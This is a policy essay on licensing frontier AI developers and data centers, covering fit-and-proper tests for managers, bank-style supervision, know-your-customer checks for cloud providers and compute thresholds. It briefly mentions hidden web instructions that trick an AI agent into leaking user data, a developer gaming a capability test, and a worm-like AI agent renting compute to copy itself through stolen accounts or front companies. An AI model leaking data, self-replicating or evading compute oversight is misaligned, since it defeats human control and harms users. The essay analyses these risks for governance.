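Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Financial regulators often base rules on an institution's type and size, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators start with the product, because a manufacturer can rarely make a pill riskier once it has left the factory.

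A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like the bank account. People keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and they can hide instructions on web pages to trick an AI agent into revealing a user's data. If the developer stops watching for these attacks, the service becomes more dangerous even though the weights stay the same. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball suggested borrowing the "matter requiring attention" from bank supervision. An examiner uses this notice to tell a bank that a practice breaks no rule but could become a serious problem.

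The comparison works less well once a developer publishes a model's weights. Later improvements in the company's monitoring don't affect copies on other people's computers, so the model's state at release matters much more, as it does with a drug. Ball's draft statute partly accounts for this by requiring courts in liability cases to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had control over it.

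Some dangers are present in a model before anyone offers it as a service. If a model can help design a pathogen, that ability is in the weights when training ends. The company's conduct then affects who can use the ability and whether anyone notices, so a regulator would want to examine both the model and the company's conduct.

The two industries also differ less than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The Food and Drug Administration inspects factories, because a careless manufacturer can contaminate the next batch of an approved medicine. In a note, they acknowledge that consumer protection rules apply to particular financial products as well as to the institutions that sell them. Regulators oversee both firms and products in each industry, so the comparison with banks supports adding oversight of the company but is a weak argument against examining a model.

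### From structure to license

Ball has been reluctant to support licensing developers. His April 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting companies opt in to certification by private bodies and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His draft statute states that liability law is better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure".

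By June 2026 he was more open to compulsory measures. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he criticized the Trump administration for approving models one by one without known standards. He suggested that the government license independent auditors, who would check each laboratory against its own safety framework. One option he listed was to bar the largest laboratories from the industry unless these auditors certified them. A compulsory certificate is a license under Guha and colleagues' definition, even if a private body issues it. He also listed milder options, such as giving certified companies some protection from liability.

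Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, doubts that enough people could do the auditing. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports his guess that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers. He asked who would choose to audit laboratories instead of working in them. His figure is a rough one from a podcast, and good auditors do not all need to be top researchers, but developers could wait a long time for a license if it depends on scarce auditors.

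No one has drafted a full licensing statute from Ball and Ramakrishnan's structure, but its main terms are fairly easy to work out. A company would apply before its spending crossed the threshold. The agency would examine the company's security, testing, staff screening and internal decision-making, and might also vet its managers and owners. Some of the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan list would work well as license conditions, such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board. In a corporate group, the license would have to bind both the parent and the subsidiary that trains the models. Otherwise the parent could overrule the subsidiary's safety staff without breaking any condition.

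The license would let the company train, store, use and release general-purpose models while spending more than $1 billion a year. This is a strange thing to license, because an unlicensed company could lawfully do the same research for $900 million a year. The law would restrict the size of a company's budget more than its activities. Thresholds in other licensing laws also exempt those just below them, but here that group could include some very capable developers.

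In the simplest version, a licensed company would not need approval for each new model, so it would avoid the repeated waits that model permits create. But the agency would have judged the company before the model existed, and even a well-run company can train a model with abilities it did not expect. The agency could require separate approval for the riskiest decisions. This would bring back model permits for a few models a year, along with some of the trouble of defining them. Aviation regulators already approve both the product and its manufacturer. The House bill would license auditors rather than developers, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

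### When a licensed company changes hands

If investors buy a licensed company's shares, the same legal entity still holds the license, but new people control it. American nuclear law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent before anyone transfers control of a reactor license, and an AI statute could copy that rule. If a buyer took only the weights, staff and computers, the license would stay with the seller, and the buyer would need its own before continuing the research.

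A spending trigger would miss some buyers. Suppose a hedge fund pays $3 billion for the weights of a frontier model and only runs it, for trading. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would not count this as research, so the fund would not need a license to hold the model. The House bill would probably miss the fund too, because the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The simplest fix is to forbid license holders from selling weights to anyone without a license.

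Mergers can also create a company that needs a license immediately. Two firms that each spend $600 million a year would not need one separately, but the merged firm would, because it would spend $1.2 billion. The firms would have to apply before closing the deal, or the law would have to give them time to comply afterward.

### Capable firms below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a more serious objection: a spending threshold leaves out smaller firms with dangerous models. The problem looks urgent given Ball's April 2025 estimate that any expensive capability would become roughly ten times cheaper within about a year. If he is right, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost about $100 million next year, and the start-up in the table could afford it several times over.

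They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, since new and poorly understood abilities will tend to appear in their models first. They suggest a second regime for the firms that trail them, if there are few enough to manage. If there are too many, they admit they have no very good answer. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict rules on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

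This reply works for dangers no one has seen before, but it is much weaker for a known danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. That model would be just as dangerous if a company trained it cheaply. If this ability is the reason for requiring a license, a spending threshold will exempt more of the relevant companies each year unless legislators keep lowering it. The House bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

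Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold helps small companies by exempting them, but the exemption lasts only while they stay small. The start-up in the table would need a license just as it was trying to double its budget and compete with the large laboratory. Investors might hesitate to pay for a training run that an agency could forbid, and if the application took a year, the laboratory could keep training while the start-up waited. Some companies would presumably hold their spending just below $1 billion.

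A grace period would reduce this problem. Ball's draft gives a newly covered company 120 days to publish its safety framework, counted from when its audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold. This is reasonable for a duty to publish, but under a licensing law it would let the company do the licensed activity for months before anyone had examined it. Lighter duties at first would also soften the change. The House bill requires continuing outside verification only from the largest developers, those that have spent at least $10 billion over 36 months.

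In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball predicted that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would try to use any central regulator with this kind of power to protect their jobs from AI, and that this would distract it from catastrophic risks. A license covering the whole company would make the regulator especially attractive to these groups, because the regulator could threaten all of a developer's products at once.

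## Fit-and-proper tests and continuing supervision of licensed firms

An agency that licenses a whole company has to judge the people who run it. Financial regulators use a fit-and-proper test to check whether a firm's owners and managers are honest, competent and financially sound enough to hold a license. The regulators then supervise the firm for as long as it operates. The UK's version is a useful model for AI because its rules are detailed and public.

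### How the UK licenses a financial firm

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone from carrying on a regulated activity, such as taking deposits, without authorization or an exemption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorizes most firms. Banks apply to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the PRA needs the FCA's consent to authorize them.

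The Act sets threshold conditions that a firm must meet when it applies and for as long as it holds the license. The firm must have enough money, staff and systems for the business it plans, and its managers must have adequate skills and act with integrity. The regulator must also be able to supervise the firm effectively, so an applicant can fail if its ownership is too complex for the regulator to follow.

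People in the most senior jobs, such as the chief executive, the chair and the head of risk, need individual approval before they start. Under the FCA's handbook, officials consider a candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence and capability, and their financial soundness. A candidate of limited means can pass the financial soundness test, but unpaid court debts or a bankruptcy may count against them.

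Each application states what the manager will be responsible for. If the firm later breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can discipline the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament introduced this for banks in 2016 because regulators had found it very hard to hold individual bankers responsible after the financial crisis. The firm must also check every year that its senior managers are still fit for their jobs.

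New owners need approval too. Anyone who wants to acquire 10 percent of a bank must notify the regulator first, and again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 percent. Officials normally have 60 working days to examine the buyer's reputation and finances and the people who would run the bank. Completing the purchase without approval is a crime.

After authorization, a firm must file regular returns and promptly disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Officials can demand documents, interview staff and order a report from an outside expert at the firm's expense. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has dedicated teams for the largest banks. American regulators have gone further and stationed examiners permanently inside some large banks.

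### An AI developer under the same rules

Most of these requirements have a fairly obvious equivalent at an AI company:

| UK financial rule | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Adequate money, staff and systems | Funds and staff for security, testing and monitoring, including if revenue collapses |
| Approval of senior managers | Approval of whoever can start a training run, release a model or grant access to the weights |
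| Approval of new owners | Approval of large investors, and of suppliers with comparable influence |
| Prompt disclosure | Reports of security breaches, dangerous model behavior, unexpected capabilities and the departure of approved managers |
| Supervisors' access to the firm | Evaluators with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff |

It makes more sense for the agency to approve people according to the decisions they can make than according to their job titles. At an AI laboratory, the person who decides to begin a risky training run may be a research director with no seat on the board.

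An executive's honesty is hard to judge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Under rules like the UK's, OpenAI would have had to explain the dismissal to its regulator, which would probably have had to approve his return. That would have given an outsider with legal powers a reason to investigate. But the regulator would also have had to take a position within days on a dispute the board had handled badly, while the company was close to collapse.

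Competence is hard to assess because the field is young. A bank can hire a head of risk who has worked through several recessions, but nobody has decades of experience with frontier models, and most people with any experience got it at a handful of companies. If the agency requires experience with frontier models, it will favor those companies and their former staff. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft suggests a better kind of record, an applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". Officials could compare what a developer predicted before each training run with what the model did.

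A newcomer has no past forecasts to show. UK banking partly addresses this with a stage called mobilization. The PRA can authorize a new bank with restrictions, typically for up to a year and with total deposits of no more than £50,000, while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. An AI agency could similarly license a new developer for small training runs, then lift the limit once it had seen how the company handled them.

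A plan for running out of money would be a more useful requirement for AI developers than the capital requirements used for banks. Bank capital absorbs losses to protect depositors, but an AI developer has no depositors, and no one knows how much capital would cover a catastrophe. If a developer went bankrupt, the administrator would have to raise cash for creditors and might sell the weights of its frontier model, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The agency could require enough reserves to pay for a year of security, plus an agreement with another licensed firm to take custody of the weights.

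Governments already have some tools for controlling foreign ownership. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. American nuclear law bars foreign control of power reactors, with exceptions since 2024 for owners from many allied countries. Neither approach handles contractual influence well. A cloud company could own 5 percent of a laboratory, supply nearly all of its computing power, and have more say over its plans than any shareholder. A licensing law would have to count such contracts as control. It would also have to address security separately from ownership, since a company with entirely domestic investors can still employ a spy or leave its model weights on a badly protected server.

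Reporting is the one element that AI law already includes. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A supervisor would want to know much more, including about changes that tend to come before an incident, such as a sharp cut to the safety team.

### What the AI proposals include

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill comes closest to a fit-and-proper test. Every permit applicant would receive a score based partly on its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. But the score would apply to the company as a whole, and the bill, unlike UK law, does not require approval of named managers.

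In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The essay's first step was for laboratories to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

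The November plan is a proposal. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators at work, but it hosts them voluntarily. They resemble the examiners inside American banks, except that a bank cannot remove its examiners. A statute could give evaluators similar protection by letting the agency choose them and letting them report to it without the company's consent. The agency would also need to rotate them, as bank regulators do, because people who spend years inside a company may start to think like its employees.

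*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but objects to letting Amodei design it, partly because Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. This is a fair reason to examine the details closely, though a truly independent evaluator would be inconvenient for Anthropic too.

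The White House accord of September 29, 2026 asks for the most supervision on paper but has no legal force. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
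- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

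Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. These commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

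Companies under the accord will choose their own auditors. These auditors report to the company's board, so the public may never learn that one found a serious problem. In UK finance, the firm pays for an outside expert's report, but the regulator decides whether the report is necessary, can pick or veto the expert, and receives the findings.

A government could also carry out the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would start with government assessors and gradually hand the work to approved private ones, while keeping the government's power to step in.

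### Should officials judge character?

Suppose a law requires developers to test a model's hacking ability before release. A company tests the model without internet access or programming tools, gets a reassuring result, and then sells the model with both. It has arguably obeyed the law while defeating the purpose of the test. Legislators could add a rule about tools, but the company might find another gap. A supervisor who can judge the managers' character would treat the episode as evidence about them and examine everything else they submit more closely.

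Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally, in his review of the 2024 draft, that if officials may not ask whether a laboratory is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be strict enough to be safe even if it is. Careful companies would then face heavier restrictions because of careless ones, and some gaps would still remain.

Yet Mowshowitz is uncomfortable with the draft's answer. Because the score includes reputation, following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit. He warns that this "could absolutely be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit", or to locking out newcomers generally. An official who wanted to punish a critic could hide the motive by giving the company a low mark for reputation, or by repeatedly asking for more documents while a rival's application went through. Executives would understand this, and many would stop criticizing the agency.

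The American government has already shown how much room for favoritism there is without clear rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants enforcement that does not depend on "political whims". But ARI also gives a reason to examine a developer's character. It says each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, a record that an agency would miss if it looked only at current promises.

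A sensible compromise is to limit the evidence officials can use. They could consider whether managers misled an evaluator, hid an incident or punished an employee for reporting one, since these acts leave records that a court can examine, but not a manager's politics or opinions about the agency. A company that openly revises a safety policy should also get more credit than one that secretly ignores it. Some widely distrusted managers would pass because no one could prove anything against them, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for preventing officials from abusing their discretion.

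### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

UK law gives applicants protections against a biased or careless official. A regulator that proposes to refuse an application must send a warning notice with its reasons and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If it still refuses, the applicant can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. In an authorization case, the tribunal can send the decision back for the regulator to reconsider, but it cannot issue the license itself.

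These protections matter less than they seem to, because many applicants withdraw when they learn that a refusal is likely. The regulator then does not have to publish its reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether it treated similar firms alike. Because there are so few AI developers, an agency ought to publish the number of withdrawals and a summary of its objections, leaving out trade secrets.

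A licensing law that sets deadlines should specify what happens when officials miss them. The UK regulators have traditionally had six months to decide a complete application from a new firm, and in 2025 the government announced plans to cut this to four. A new firm does not get a license just because the decision is late, but if officials miss the deadline on a change of ownership, the law treats the buyer as approved. For AI, approval by default would protect a company from deliberate delay, but it would be dangerous if the agency was late because the application was unusually worrying. A better rule might let a court order a decision within a few days.

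The Center for AI Policy's draft also sets a deadline and allows appeals. Drawing its judges at random makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly official, although similar applicants could draw panels with very different standards. The agency would have to update its scoring rules at least once a year and explain any decision not to require a listed precaution. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory within the previous three years. Mowshowitz worries that the employment rule is too harsh, and three years is a long time in this field. Someone joining the agency in December 2026 would have to have left their laboratory by December 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

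The draft also weakens judicial review as a safeguard. A court could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only with clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority, or that removing the rule would pose no major security risk. A company could therefore appeal its own score but would struggle to challenge the standard behind it. This would be a serious weakness if the agency wrote a criterion with one disfavored company in mind.

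### Does supervision change what firms do?

The best evidence from banking concerns continuing supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how the same American banks fared under federal and state supervisors, who examine them in turn. The law fixes the rotation, so neither the bank nor the supervisor chooses who comes next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks. The rules were the same in both cases, so these differences came from the supervisors.

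That result supports both sides of the argument about discretion, because it shows that supervisors can change what firms do but also that a firm's treatment depends on who examines it. The study linked the state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources. It found no support for the theory that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them later. Officials at an AI agency might feel similar pressure at the national level if they thought a strict decision would help China.

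In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used a regional supervisor's 1983 move from Little Rock to Dallas as a natural experiment. The office supervised American savings institutions, and most of its supervisory staff did not follow it to Dallas. Examinations became less frequent, and the institutions in its region took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

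Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Some were the type of notice that Ball suggested borrowing for AI. An embedded evaluator who can only write reports could also find problems that the company doesn't fix, so the agency needs to decide in advance what it will do when a company ignores a finding.

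Evidence on vetting managers is weaker. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the UK's senior-manager rules, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved individuals' behavior. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. Vetting can also fail badly. In 2010, under an earlier version of the rules, the UK's regulator approved a Methodist minister with little banking experience as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later, the bank disclosed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall.

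AI supervisors would have much less evidence to work with than bank supervisors do. A bank examiner can recognize a bad loan and compare thousands of banks over many years, including hundreds that failed. An AI agency would supervise only a handful of companies, using tests that researchers are still inventing. It could go years without a disaster and be unable to tell whether it had approved the right managers or been lucky.

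## Licensing data centers and cloud providers

A data center is easier to assess than a manager's character because an inspector can count the chips, read the electricity meter and test the locks. A regulator that licenses computing facilities can therefore start from facts it can verify, although those facts don't show whether a particular model is safe.

### Microsoft's blueprint

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Microsoft, which rents out data centers. Its blueprint *Governing AI* (May 2023) called for licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the data centers that host the models. To get a license, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls.

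The operator would also have continuing duties. It would exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator and, in sensitive cases, check who was using a model. If an AI system ran something like a power grid, the operator would need its own means of intervening in case the developer's safeguards failed.

Developers would have to "know the cloud", which means using only licensed data centers. Microsoft also suggests, as "one possible approach", that operators could report heavy computing use that looks like a large training run, so that a regulator could investigate. This may be the most important part of the plan, because the license would otherwise mainly protect models from theft. Reporting would make it hard for an unlicensed developer to hide a training run, since the company renting out the chips would notice it.

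Microsoft sells the service that it wanted the government to license. It had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and it ran OpenAI's models for customers. Security rules that Microsoft can easily afford might push smaller cloud companies out of the market. The blueprint says developers would be able to choose among several licensed vendors or build their own data centers, but few developers can afford to build their own.

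The blueprint also switches between licensing data centers and licensing their operators. Licensing each data center lets the regulator inspect a new site before anyone trains a model there. If the operator holds one license for all its sites, it can open a new one without waiting, and the regulator has to rely on the company to run it to the same standard as the others.

### Checking a customer

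Two proposals from people with a smaller commercial stake reached similar conclusions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts for compute providers the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that a cloud provider could check whether a developer has the necessary license before renting it the chips.

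Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for 25,000 chips for 120 days, and the law requires a license to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The cloud company would go through four steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The start-up provides its registration papers and the names of its directors and main owners. The cloud company checks these against government registries and sanctions lists.
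2. **Estimate the size of the job.** The order comes to 72 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the start-up uses 40 percent of that capacity, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.
3. **Check the license.** The job is over the threshold, so the start-up has to show that it has permission.
4. **Report or refuse.** If the start-up has no license, the cloud company refuses the order, tells the regulator, or does both.

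The second step depends on an assumption about utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. At peak speed, the same order would come to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A cautious regulator might count orders at peak speed to avoid missing any large run, but it would then also require licenses from customers whose actual total is well under the threshold.

Customers often add chips over time, so Egan and Heim would have providers monitor usage continuously and start identity checks before a customer reaches the threshold. They also list warning signs that a provider might have to report, such as unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for much more computing power than today's leading models needed. The last sign would flag nearly every honest developer about to train a bigger model, so officials would need a way to clear familiar developers quickly.

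Identity checks would have another use if AI agents began renting computers for themselves. Egan and Heim mention a model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself. Requiring a real legal entity behind every large cloud account would make this harder, though an agent could still use a stolen account or a front company.

Banking also shows that such rules achieve little if no one enforces them. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, both reporting and customers' efforts to avoid it rose sharply.

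Another problem is that several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models. Under this scheme, Google or Microsoft could learn when a rival planned to train its next model and how large the run would be, and could delay the rival's order by asking for more documents. A licensing law could limit this by letting the developer send its documents directly to the regulator, which would tell the provider only whether to go ahead.

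### What the provider can see

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code or data. They can still learn a good deal, because they need to bill customers and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and studied their privacy policies to find out what they collect:

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
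|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | What kind of job it is and how much computing it used | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
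| Code, training data, model design | What the model is and how the developer trained it | Providers do not normally see this |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to be fairly distinctive. Tens of thousands of chips would run at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging data with one another in regular patterns but communicating little with the outside world. A public chatbot would look different because its traffic rises and falls with demand.

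Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize such patterns. One group's classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from a university computing center. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centers are more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and a classifier gets 5 percent of each group wrong. It would catch nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. The provider could follow up on those 50 jobs, but it should not cut off a customer because of a flag alone.

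A provider cannot tell from these records whether a developer used dangerous biological data, ran the safety tests it promised or trained the model described in its license application. Some modern chips can run code in a sealed environment and issue a certificate about that code. Developers might one day use such certificates to prove these things without revealing their secrets. When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, no one had shown that this worked for training frontier models.

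A compute provider can usually tell that a very large job is running and who is paying for it. To find out whether the model is dangerous, a regulator has to ask the developer or test the model.

### How fast a cluster has to be

Legislators usually set the threshold for a data center by its peak speed in FLOP/s, because they cannot measure its total operations before anyone has used it.

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s has about 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40 percent utilization, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Smaller clusters take longer:

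| Chips | Peak speed | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 29 days |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 289 days |
| 760 | 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s | More than 10 years |

A threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore miss many facilities that can train a 10^26 FLOP model. The start-up's 25,000 chips have a quarter of that speed, but they can train such a model in under four months. To catch every training run of that size, the facility threshold would have to be several times lower.

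Estimates of how many chips a training run needs can easily be wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. But that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so around 38,000 would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. A regulator that relied on the 60,000 figure would leave out some clusters it meant to cover.

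The law also has to state what kind of operation it counts, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the same cluster can be above or below a threshold depending on which figure its owner reports. American export rules avoid this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The result, called total processing performance, is about 15,800 for an H100 in either case.

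### American rules so far

No American law requires a data center to have a license before a company can train a frontier model there. Officials have tried several measures that come close to licensing, mostly aimed at foreign customers.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s and a fast internal network. Companies did not need permission to run these clusters. The reporting requirement ended when the order was repealed in 2025.

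The order also led to a proposed rule for cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that American providers would have had to verify customers' identities and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited or restricted service to particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions. Heim and colleagues note that providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The power to cut off customers would have applied only to malicious hacking, not to customers whose models might become dangerous later.

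Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposal partly to a separate 2021 order, so the repeal of Biden's order did not remove the proposal's whole legal basis. But Commerce has apparently done little with the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

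The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to licensing facilities. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world, and it created authorizations for data centers. A company based in the United States or one of 18 close partners could apply once and then equip data centers in many countries without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to meet security and reporting standards and keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and those partner countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one other country. Companies based elsewhere could apply for authorizations limited to a single country.

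These authorizations would have let officials set security conditions before the chips arrived, much as Microsoft had suggested. But they applied only to data centers abroad, so an American company could have installed the same chips in the United States without seeking permission.

The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports that the draft would have required government approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide.

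A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion rule and changes how export controls treat rented computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 2009, Commerce had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in another country. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

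The new rule requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a license, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

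This law is in force and makes some data centers depend on official permission, but it is the exporter who needs the license, and the requirement depends on where the customer comes from. The new threshold is also less than a hundredth of the one in Biden's order. A customer with 760 chips would need over ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers many customers who are far from the frontier. That breadth makes sense for officials who want to slow a rival country's whole AI industry, but it would give a safety regulator a great deal of paperwork about ordinary businesses.

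Congress is also considering the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) says the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It would give providers more legal certainty when they report a customer.

### Reactors and data centers

Nuclear power is a natural comparison because the United States licenses specific plants at specific places. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a site for matters such as earthquakes, flooding and emergency plans, and can approve it before the company has chosen a reactor. Once a plant is running, inspectors work there full time, and the operator needs permission for changes that could significantly affect safety.

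An AI regulator could borrow the practice of early site approval. Officials would review a data center's physical security, network and staff screening during construction, and a developer with a licensed model could later use the site without a second security review. This would save time because building a large data center takes much longer than training a model.

The comparison is weaker once the data center is running. A reactor does one job for decades, and moving its fuel out of the plant takes heavy equipment. A data center may go from training a language model to forecasting the weather to serving thousands of companies within a few months, and its most dangerous product is a file that a thief can copy over a network. Officials can examine most of what could go wrong at a reactor before they approve it, but when they approve a data center they still know little about the models its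 customers will train.

Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to other operators of critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water companies. That comparison seems to fit the license itself better than the nuclear model does, because a water company's license also covers a service with many customers. The nuclear model fits a small number of secure sites used only for frontier training.

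### Developers that own their data centers

Checking customers works best when the provider and the developer have different interests. A cloud company that reports an unlicensed start-up loses one customer, but Google, which trains its models in its own data centers, would have to report itself. Heim and colleagues also worry about close partners, such as Microsoft with OpenAI or Amazon with Anthropic, because both companies gain when the model improves quickly.

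The proposal would treat a company's internal use of its chips like any other customer's, so calling a training run "internal" would not exempt it from the rules. It also suggests direct inspections, a whistleblower scheme and rules that keep the data center business independent from the laboratory. That independence would be hard to achieve at a company that designs its chips, data centers and models together, so enforcement would probably have to rely mainly on inspections.

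*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would add a control further up the supply chain by letting companies accumulate large numbers of the latest chips only if they accepted oversight of their training runs. This would apply equally to cloud companies and developers that build for themselves, since both need chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programs each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

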